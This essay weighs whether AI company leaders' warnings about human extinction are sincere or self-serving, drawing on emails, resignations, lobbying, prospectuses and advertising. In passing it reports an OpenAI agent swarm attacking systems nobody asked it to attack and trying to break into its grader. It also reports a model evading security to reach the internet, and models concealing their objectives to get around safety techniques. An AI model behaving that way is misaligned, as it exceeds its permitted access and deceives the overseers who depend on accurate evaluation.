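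In *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), an edited transcript from Open Philanthropy, Amodei mostly argues against Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that had made people happy in thousands of tests. It did this by making them smile, and once it could produce smiles directly, it covered everything in smiley faces. Amodei called this "a very strangely written AI", because a machine that could make people smile would need a detailed understanding of them. He suggested that many "potentially world-ending AIs" would misunderstand the world in some basic way and fail before they threatened anyone. When Yudkowsky described an AI whose plans all ended with tiny machines consuming the Earth, Amodei replied that people could shut it off.

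Alexander is right that Amodei was discussing the end of the world before he could profit from the subject, but wrong that he was giving "the exact same warnings", because Amodei was one of the sceptics in that discussion.

By July 2017 Dario Amodei was working on safety at OpenAI, then still a non-profit with about 55 staff. He told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that he could see no reason in principle why AGI couldn't destroy humanity. But he called this a "tail risk" and disagreed with people at MIRI who thought it the likely outcome. He said there was perhaps a better than even chance that the way to make AGI safe would become clear as it got closer. He compared his work to installing a fire alarm, which is worth doing even if the smoke turns out to come from a barbecue. He also said he had "no interest in getting rich from AGI" and was not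 trying to slow AI down.

Amodei has since become much more alarmed and now wants to slow development. His alarm has grown along with his stake in the industry, as we would expect if the interest claim were true. But AI has also improved enormously, so anyone who feared very powerful AI in 2017 had more reason to fear it by 2026. The early record shows that Amodei didn't invent the danger to promote Anthropic, but it doesn't show why he now thinks the danger is greater.

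In his blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, written in 2015 before OpenAI existed, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more likely to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. His post goes further than the 2023 statement he later signed, which only ranks AI alongside pandemics.

Altman was close to having something to sell, however. He ran Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and on 25 May 2015 he emailed Elon Musk about starting an AI laboratory. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection released through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI and the company's response. Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.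 He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", owned by a non-profit, whose researchers would earn "startup-like compensation if it works".

Less than two weeks later, *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’* (Galef, 2015) reported on an interview at a technology conference. Altman said in the interview that AI would probably end the world, but that "there'll be great companies" before it did. He also said that if he were president, he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research.

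Alexander would say that Altman's fear was sincere because it came before the company. Critics reply that the fear was the argument for founding OpenAI, so it was a sales pitch from the start. Both could be true. Someone seeking donors and recruits has a plan to sell even without a product, so Altman's words in 2015 are weaker evidence of sincerity than Amodei's in 2013. The blog post is the strongest evidence among Altman's early statements because it came before he approached Musk.

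### The founders' emails

Some of the emails in *OpenAI Email Archives* express clear worry. In November 2015 Altman proposed bylaws that would require the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. In February 2016 Musk answered a question about salaries by saying to offer more. He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be "really bad news" if it won.

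The founders also thought hard about publicity. In June 2015 Altman and Musk were planning a public letter on regulation. Altman advised releasing it after the laboratory was under way, with a message saying he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed. He suspected more people would support the letter once it was out. Musk answered, "Agree on all". This exchange is the critics' best evidence in the early emails because it shows Altman timing a public statement about safety to suit his own project, though it doesn't show that he disbelieved what the letter would say.

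Before the launch that December, Greg Brockman, a co-founder, wanted an announcement that would appeal to the researchers OpenAI hoped to hire. Musk wanted the public to root for OpenAI as well, and he wanted to announce $1 billion in funding because $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent", Musk wrote. On launch day, with DeepMind preparing counteroffers, Altman reported that the recruits felt they had "do the right thing" on their side. He also asked to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

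A moral purpose clearly helped OpenAI to hire. But in their draft of the announcement's opening paragraphs, which they expected everyone to read, Altman and Musk promised to benefit humanity as a whole and didn't mention extinction. This suggests that they didn't think fear was their best advertisement.

The emails do reveal one motive that the founders kept from the public. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, wrote that the laboratory should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He thought that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup". Two months later, in a draft answer for *Wired*, Brockman admitted that OpenAI might not always give its research away, but he did not mention recruitment. A similar email about extinction would be strong evidence for the charge of salesmanship.

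Private messages can also contain exaggeration. In a July 2017 email, Sutskever predicted to Musk that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years, and that in as little as four there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". Nobody had solved robotics by 2020. The email suggests that OpenAI's scientists believed their own optimistic forecasts, but it also resembled a sales pitch, because Musk was a major donor and the same email included a request to go from 600 specialised chips to 5,000.

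The OpenAI founders' best-known private worry was more about people than machines. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes a 2017 email in which Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the structure under discussion could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They also wondered whether Altman had "political goals". The fear was useful to them because they were negotiating over who would run the company, but it would have been an odd argument to make if they thought Musk would find AGI ridiculous.

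Both sides in the lawsuit had reason to select emails that helped them. OpenAI published some to show that Musk had questioned its non-profit structure from the beginning, and said it later realised that the structure would have to change to attract enough capital. When the case reached a jury in 2026, lawyers also showed diary entries and text messages, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued in closing that $13 billion from Microsoft had allowed Altman and Brockman to enrich themselves while they failed to put safety first. As Fortune (2026) reported in May, Musk lost because he had brought his claims too late, so the outcome is weak evidence of whether OpenAI's leaders had meant what they said about safety.

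### The New Yorker's investigation

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in the New Yorker. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) describes memos by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Amodei, which Farrow and Marantz called "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". The allegations, if true, make Altman less credible on any subject, including extinction, but they are not direct evidence that he thinks AI is safe. Sutskever and Amodei later founded AI companies that compete with OpenAI, though they wrote the memos before they left.

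Alexander quotes better evidence about Amodei from the investigation. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley gave executives a presentation on how to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race, perhaps through a coalition of labs that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. Hedley recalls that Brockman kept returning to the questions "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

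Proposing an international body to a few colleagues would not have won any customers, so the episode suggests that Amodei's worry was more than advertising. It also supports the critics, since the man who asked about money co-founded OpenAI and later became its president. Hedley was recalling events from almost a decade earlier, and he had sided with Amodei in the argument.

A private warning is weaker evidence of sincerity when the listener is powerful. *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026), a *Lawfare* interview with the two reporters, covers how Altman sells OpenAI's products to regulators and world leaders as well as to investors. A warning he gives a president in private could be part of that effort. What he tells a friend with no money or authority would be better evidence of what he believes.

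### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the industry. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. "Neither company is acting responsibly", he wrote, and accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quotes his prediction of "superhuman systems" that could break into any computer, transform whole fields overnight and gain "real power and resources". He said that AI developers sincerely fear it could kill everyone before the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt."

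Coxon's accusation was narrower than many of the headlines. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, not fake. In his account, researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they thought a competitor would go faster if they stopped, and he didn't think private companies should make that decision alone. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its rivals, but feared that it would. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped staff justify pressing ahead.

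Anthropic's Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10 per cent the next day, in a public reply that began "Jacob is correct here". He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". His estimate covers ten years, while Coxon was talking about the end of the decade, so Hubinger agrees more clearly with him about what Anthropic's staff believe than about how soon the danger might arrive.

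*The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that other researchers joined in. Samuel Marks, also at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, said that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". On Twin Cities PBS, Amrith Ramkumar, a reporter who had interviewed Coxon, said that Coxon's colleagues could easily have distanced themselves from him.

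Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees had to stay for six before they could keep any of their shares. He told Axios that he therefore no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Neither he nor Anthropic has said publicly what the shares were worth, but Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars.

He did not yet own the shares, so he gave up future pay rather than savings. But if he had cared only about money and attention, he could have waited two months and published the same posts. He didn't wait, which is good evidence that he meant them.

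Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, so his posts may have made him richer if the critics are right that talk of extinction raises the value of AI companies. Otherwise, he damaged his own investment by calling OpenAI irresponsible.

### Kokotajlo and Hinton

Daniel Kokotajlo took a more direct financial risk when he left OpenAI in 2024. Alexander says Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company, even though this could have cost him $2 million in shares. He then started a non-profit to warn about AI, which he thinks has about an 80 per cent chance of killing everyone.

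People resign for many reasons, including boredom and a bad manager, so a resignation alone reveals little about their views on extinction. But Kokotajlo could have kept the money by agreeing to keep quiet when he left. He risked it for the freedom to criticise OpenAI, which few people would do without something serious to say. The amount he expected to lose when he refused is the relevant evidence of his sincerity, even if he lost less in the end.

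Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and has put the chance that it destroys humanity at between 10 and 50 per cent. He probably gave up much less by leaving than Kokotajlo did. He was 75 and already famous, and Axios notes that the Google researchers who resigned over safety had worked there for years and had presumably kept their shares. Leaving did free him from an employer's interests, which makes his later statements easier to trust. Kokotajlo's warning comes closest to the costly one in the earlier numerical example, and Hinton's fits it much less well.

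### Replies from the critics

Critics can accept that all of these people are sincere, as Seymour does with Coxon and Hubinger. A sincere speaker may even be better publicity than a paid one, because audiences can usually tell when someone is reading a script. If investors heard only that Anthropic was building something tremendously powerful, it would not matter that Coxon had resigned in horror. Critics who argue this way can still claim that warnings help the companies, but they can no longer accuse the speakers of lying.

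People who leave can also gain from it. Coxon's main post had more than 150 million views within two days. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit that works on AI alignment, and Kokotajlo has one too. Organisations that warn about AI need donors who believe in the danger. These incentives are a reasonable concern about what such people say after they leave, but they explain the decision to leave less well. Coxon couldn't have known his post would be seen so widely, and most people who resign on principle get no audience.

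Newport was more shocked by the replies from Anthropic's staff than by the resignation. He recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. That did not happen within months, though the engineer may have been sincere. Forlini (2026) complains that Coxon frightened people without telling them what to do, a criticism that would be fair even if his whole warning were true.

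The people who stay at AI companies are in a weaker position to rebut the charge. Hubinger and Marks continued to work for a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public, and they gave up nothing obvious by issuing their warnings. Marks's remark about seniority fits either side's account, since senior employees know more about the technology and usually own more of the company. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including co-founders of Anthropic, signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development (Fortune, 2026). Signing required little sacrifice, although the policy could be expensive for the signatories if the government adopted it.

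Hubinger's 10 per cent estimate of the chance of extinction may make Anthropic's technology sound impressive. His admission that "we do not yet have a plan" is harder to explain as advertising, because it makes the company sound unprepared, and an employee trying only to impress investors would have left it out.

Private records could still show that a particular speaker is insincere. The clearest proof would be a message in which someone who publicly gives a high chance of extinction tells a trusted colleague that the danger is negligible. Instructions to a press office to make an estimate more frightening before a fundraising round would be nearly as strong evidence. Emails about when to publish a warning, like Altman's about the regulation letter, are much weaker evidence, because sincere campaigners also time their warnings.

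In the published emails from May 2015 to August 2017, no founder of OpenAI writes that the danger isn't real, although some passages are blacked out. Musk's lawyers had good reason to look for such a message, since it would have helped them argue that Altman had betrayed the company's purpose. If they produced none, that would be modest evidence in Altman's favour. It would be almost no evidence about Amodei or Hubinger, because the lawsuit was about OpenAI and far less has come out about what Anthropic's leaders say to one another.

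## What companies do: lobbying, fundraising and advertising

A company's lobbying, fundraising and advertising are easier to observe than its leaders' beliefs, and they are more directly relevant to the claim that warnings serve companies' interests. The effects of warnings on regulation, investment and sales need to be tested separately, because a warning that impresses investors might also bring expensive regulation.

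### Europe and California

In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate committee that if AI goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong", and proposed that a government agency license the most powerful models. A month later Time magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials, mostly in 2022, to soften the EU's AI Act. The act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and some legislators wanted to count general-purpose models as high-risk too. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, even if people could use it in high-risk ways. If legislators accepted this, most of the cost of compliance would fall on the businesses that used the model. The European Parliament's draft of June 2023 didn't class general-purpose models as high-risk, though it gave their makers some separate duties. The final law of 2024 requires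 makers of the largest models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks.

One can consistently think that GPT-3 was harmless and that a far stronger model might not be. But Altman also said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the act, a remark he withdrew within days. He was calling for regulation in general while resisting the most comprehensive law under consideration, like Rushkoff's man in the bar who shouts "hold me back!" But the European lobbying doesn't look like regulatory capture, because OpenAI was asking for lighter duties for itself. The licensing scheme could have kept out newcomers, but Congress never enacted it.

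California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, was a better test because it targeted catastrophes. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down, and the state could have sued them over mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the direct costs would have fallen on a handful of rich companies. Investors in start-ups objected that small firms would suffer indirectly if the fear of lawsuits led Meta to stop giving away its models.

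OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the bill would drive engineers out of California and that such rules should come from the federal government. Two former employees, one of them Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it". Musk, who had signed the pause letter, supported the bill even though he owned an AI company.

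Anthropic took a middle position. In July it asked for changes to the bill, including one that would bar the state from suing until a catastrophe had happened or was about to happen. After the legislature made many of these changes, Amodei told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill.

Most large AI companies fought SB 1047, although we would expect them to have backed such a law if they were using fear to get rules that only they could afford. Their opposition is good evidence against regulatory capture by the industry as a whole, but it also shows that OpenAI was unwilling to accept liability despite its public warnings. Meta's opposition was at least consistent, because its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had never endorsed the warnings. In 2014 he had invited Musk to a meeting to try to persuade him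 to tone them down.

### The milder laws and David Sacks

California passed a weaker law, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but it creates no new liability for catastrophes. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant if it had already signed the EU's code of practice or agreed to tests by the federal government.

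New York's RAISE Act became milder before it was signed. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained that the bill was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. Trade groups and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it more strongly. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed that version, which takes effect in January 2027.

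The companies' support for these laws is weak evidence of whether they are sincere, because the laws burden them so little. Anthropic pointed out that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and other leading laboratories already followed. A $1 million fine is also trivial for a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

Sacks made his accusation in October 2025, between the signing of the two laws. Clark had just published an essay about his fear of the systems his company was building. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups.

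Amodei answered a week later. He said that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue from its main requirements, and that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them were its customers. He added that Anthropic preferred a single federal standard but that Congress hadn't passed one.

The exemption is a strong reply to what Sacks said, because a company trying to crush small rivals would hardly support a law that leaves them out. It is a weaker reply to the complaint that Anthropic gains over its large rivals. The political scientist Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei consistently asks for regulation "only of the sort that gives Anthropic a comparative advantage", because Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Such a rule costs Anthropic almost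 nothing, while a competitor with a smaller safety team has to hire people. But any company that adopts a good practice early and then wants everyone to follow it would gain the same advantage, whatever its motive. To tell whether Anthropic is seeking that advantage, we need cases where it asked for something that would also hurt Anthropic.

### Washington and the campaign money

The fight over whether Congress should override state AI laws comes closer to such a case. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI companies from state rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. In May the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta supported the ban, according to the Financial Times. Amodei opposed it in the New York Times in June, and the Senate voted 99 to one to remove it. Another attempt failed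 in Congress that December. President Trump then signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that by November 2026 Amodei was arguing that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling". States would remain free to go further in most areas. Amodei also wanted existing liability to continue, so that a company couldn't defend itself merely by showing it had followed the new rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on both points.

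Both positions would expose Anthropic to burdens that a company seeking regulatory capture should avoid. An established company usually wants one national rule that it helped to write, protection from stricter state laws, and some immunity in return for compliance. OpenAI's request of March 2025 fits this pattern much better than Anthropic's position does. Still, Amodei was describing a law that Congress had not written, and Anthropic asked for limits on liability in 2024, when California's bill was close to passing. How it lobbies on the details of legislation will therefore be a better test of its aims.

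Campaign spending is similarly split. A political committee called Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million, mainly from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Brockman's wife. It supports candidates who want light national rules for AI and opposes those who favour strict state rules. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own committees for state elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

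The people who complain of regulatory capture have spent several times as much on elections as Anthropic, the company they accuse. Anthropic's $20 million may still have been self-interested. But if spreading fear were an easy way for the industry to get favourable rules, it would be strange for so much of its money to go to the other side.

Brockman's own position is unclear. Lotz reports that on 30 November 2026 he and Altman published an essay calling for shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. The essay and the donations don't strictly contradict each other, since someone can want strict national rules and no state ones. But if a campaign against state rules succeeds, companies will face hardly any rules until Congress passes a national law.

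### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In January 2026 Amodei was still asking for fairly modest measures. According to Semafor, these were controls on chip exports to China, research into safe AI, and transparency rules. By September he wanted the whole industry to slow down.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for the change. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, during tests at OpenAI, a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including systems at the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to break into the program that graded their performance. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

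Amodei's plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each leading AI company with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting model training. He also said that Anthropic's earlier safety work had already led to accusations of hype and regulatory capture.

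The essay drew much more criticism of this kind. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, says "frontier" is a word that "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat". He notes that the essay appeared within days of Coxon's resignation and of an Anthropic report on criminal misuse of its models, and concludes that existential risk serves as the company's marketing. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests a different commercial motive, since a race costing billions may not be the best sales pitch.

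Karpf thinks Amodei means what he says, but writes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". He also rejects the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors. Supervisors have influence because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf likens evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron. He adds that evaluators who are paid a fifth as much as the company staff they sit beside will eventually apply for jobs at the company.

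The objection about enforcement is a good one, but Amodei partly shares it, since he asked governments to require the same of other companies. The moat argument depends on how a limit works. If every company has to slow down equally, the leader stays ahead, and in September that was arguably Anthropic. If the limit applies only to companies at the frontier, others can catch up. Altman and Musk, the rivals who would lose most if the ranking stayed the same, both responded favourably. They may have thought a slowdown would give them time to catch up, or shared Amodei's fears. All three would gain if the rules discouraged new competitors.

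Critics who worry about extinction complain instead that Anthropic doesn't take Amodei's warnings seriously enough. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence while setting a better example on safety. He calls its best standard "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think leading others up to it justifies the race.

### A six-week delay

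On 30 November Amodei published a second essay and announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November until at least January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, and that it was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, after moving dozens in the preceding months. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use that model in research on improving later ones.

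A company gives up more by taking these measures than by publishing an essay. Amodei observed that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, a six-week delay would use up almost half of it.

The timing also makes the delay informative. After reading Anthropic's share-sale documents in October, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the company would admit evaluators but would not otherwise slow down unless the whole industry did. Anthropic slowed down in November. Karpf had predicted that Amodei's proposals would be open to revision whenever they got in Anthropic's way. That may still happen, but this time the company went further than it had promised.

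The cost of the delay is easy to exaggerate, though. Anthropic can keep selling its existing models in the meantime, and chips that aren't training a new model can serve paying customers. Some of the extra time was for protecting the new model from theft, which any company would want to do. Outsiders also can't know how ready Anthropic was to begin in November. If Albergotti is right that the race is bad for business, a six-week pause might even please investors, although Anthropic has signed computing contracts that require payment whether or not it uses the machines.

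OpenAI had slowed down too. In September it delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around its security measures and gained unauthorised access to the internet. We can infer less about OpenAI's motives from this delay than about Anthropic's from its decision, because any company has ordinary reasons to stop and fix an embarrassing security failure.

### Do warnings attract investors?

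Many critics take it for granted that talk of extinction raises the value of AI companies. Economists have a standard way to check such a claim, the event study. It compares a company's share price after some piece of news with what the price would probably have done anyway. The difference is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = R − (α + β × M)

R is the share's actual return on the day and M is the return of the whole market. We estimate α and β from the share's earlier returns. α is its average return when the market doesn't move, and β is how much its return tends to change for each percentage point change in the market's return. Suppose β is 1.2, α is close to zero, and the market falls by 1 per cent on the day of a warning. We would expect the share to fall by 1.2 per cent. If it falls by only 0.2 per cent, the abnormal return is plus 1 per cent.

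One such result would mean little, because shares move for many reasons. If the share's unexplained daily movements have a standard deviation of 1.5 per cent, a movement of 1 per cent is ordinary. Averaging over nine warnings would reduce the standard error to 1.5/√9, or 0.5 per cent, so an average abnormal return of 1 per cent would be two standard errors from zero and worth taking seriously.

Apparently no one has published an event study of extinction warnings. The closest is probably *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who studied US bond yields around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields usually fell and stayed lower for weeks. They consider fear of extinction as one of several things that could move interest rates, but they studied model releases rather than warnings, and bond yields don't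 show whether an AI company has become more valuable.

A proper study would be difficult. For most of the period neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares, and private investors set a new price only every few months. Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet own stakes in AI companies, but their other businesses could obscure an effect on those stakes. Researchers would also have to find nine warnings that didn't coincide with other news. Amodei's second essay would be a poor choice, because Altman and Brockman published theirs on the same day and Google DeepMind had credited AI's self-improvement for its latest model the day before.

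Without such a study, we have only weaker evidence. Anthropic, whose leaders talk about catastrophe more than most, had raised $141 billion by October 2026, according to Mowshowitz. But it also had fast-growing sales and positive cash flow, which are enough to attract investors. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI, grew in value from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT appeared. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, compared AI to a microwave oven and said he had never worried about it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon also played down the danger. If frightening investors were a well-known way to raise a company's value, more of these executives would presumably have tried it.

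The timing of some fundraising rounds also suggests that Altman and Amodei thought optimism would help them raise money more than warnings would. In September 2024 Altman published an essay about the "Intelligence Age" that did not mention extinction, and nine days later OpenAI announced that it had raised $6.6 billion. In October Amodei published a long essay on how AI could cure diseases and end poverty, a month before Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic. Critics can reply that OpenAI needed the warnings only at the start, when it had no product, and dropped them once it had something to sell. This fits Altman's record fairly well, but it would mean that the warnings don't explain the much larger sums OpenAI raised later.

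Business journalists have mostly assumed that warnings of extinction hurt a share sale. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* imagined the difficulty facing the lawyers after Coxon's resignation and drafted mock warnings for the prospectus. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* treated the episode as a problem for Anthropic. These journalists may be right, but like the critics, they are guessing how investors will react.

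### What the share-sale filings tell investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must describe the main risks to its business, and shareholders can sue if it omits an important one. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had filed its paperwork to go public, saying it expected the news to leak (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*). Anthropic's prospectus became public on 26 October.

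Anthropic's list of risks is unusually long. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of them out of 335, or 28 per cent. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, used 38 pages out of more than 250, or about 15 per cent. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, gave word counts of 69,800 for Anthropic, 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta. Length is only a rough guide, because much of the list concerns ordinary matters such as keeping staff and paying for computers.

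In its S-1, Anthropic makes the extraordinary admission that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company acknowledges that people inside it share this concern. It tells investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so it may become less able to measure how well they are aligned. It also doubts that the whole insurance industry could cover the damage from a catastrophic accident. Mills adds that four of Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' real systems during security tests, though the company found no sign that they were pursuing aims of their own.

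The prospectus is weak evidence either that Anthropic believes its warnings or that it is using them as a sales pitch. Once Hubinger had publicly put the chance of extinction above 10 per cent, the company's lawyers could hardly have left the subject out.

How Anthropic's prospectus describes the risks is more revealing than the fact that it mentions them. Mowshowitz, who read it closely, thinks it plays the danger down "quite a lot". He says it mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and is written to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. According to Nolan, Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. An investor who read only that AI "could pose" such a risk would probably not guess a figure so high. If Anthropic thought that fear of extinction attracted investors, it would be odd to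 tone down the danger in its prospectus. But its lawyers may simply have preferred cautious wording.

Other parts of the prospectus support the critics' case. In a letter to prospective shareholders, Anthropic's founders write that to build AI is "to harness cognition itself", and that anything so powerful can do harm as well as good. They mention the danger and the power in the same sentence, as Serazio would expect. Ortutay, a reporter for the Associated Press, says the company's main selling point is AI's enormous risk combined with its enormous potential.

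Mowshowitz also reads Anthropic's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, which the company says it needs to keep up with its rivals. Amodei had written in September that this process should go ahead "very carefully, if at all". The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) describes a similar tension in a draft of the prospectus, where Anthropic said that the returns on its safety spending were unclear and that it had to keep releasing models to stay competitive. So even if the warnings don't attract investors, Anthropic is asking investors to fund what it warns about.

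### Advertising

If warnings of extinction helped sell AI to customers, advertisements would be a natural place to find them. Serazio, a professor of communication, studied more than 70 recent television commercials for AI. Their themes included efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. In some, people let AI organise a book club, write a child's fan letter or deal with a eulogy.

Serazio connects these commercials to his earlier research on social media. He argues that YouTube and Instagram became popular because their owners presented them as places for genuine self-expression. AI is artificial by definition and many people dislike it, so advertisers have to make it seem acceptable in the most personal parts of life. They sometimes fail, as when Google stopped showing its fan-letter commercial during the 2024 Olympics after viewers objected that a child should write her own.

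The commercials don't support the idea that companies sell AI through fear. Serazio would say that the warnings, which reach people as news, already show that the technology is powerful, so the commercials can present it as friendly. This is possible, but it is hard to test because frightening and reassuring messages both count as part of the sales pitch. His study describes the commercials' content and doesn't measure how either kind of message affects sales.

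The evidence that a reputation for safety helps to sell AI is better. Anthropic courts business customers by stressing how careful it is, and its Super Bowl commercials in February 2026 promised to keep advertisements out of Claude as OpenAI was introducing them in ChatGPT. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that responsible practices also help with hiring. He says many people joined Anthropic because of one, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, in the hope that competitors will copy the practice.

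A reputation for safety is valuable only if customers and recruits think there is some danger. Volvo could not have built a business on safe cars if nobody worried about accidents. Anthropic therefore has a commercial interest in people taking the risks of AI seriously, and this is probably the best-supported part of the interest claim. But customers may mostly care about leaked data and unreliable answers. If so, a company gains nothing with them by saying that it doesn't know how to control its future products.

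### What the warnings cost

Opponents can also use companies' warnings against them. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026), the suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own statements that AI could threaten humanity. The suit may well fail, and filing one costs little, but the companies' lawyers have to take it seriously, and any new warning could be used as further evidence.

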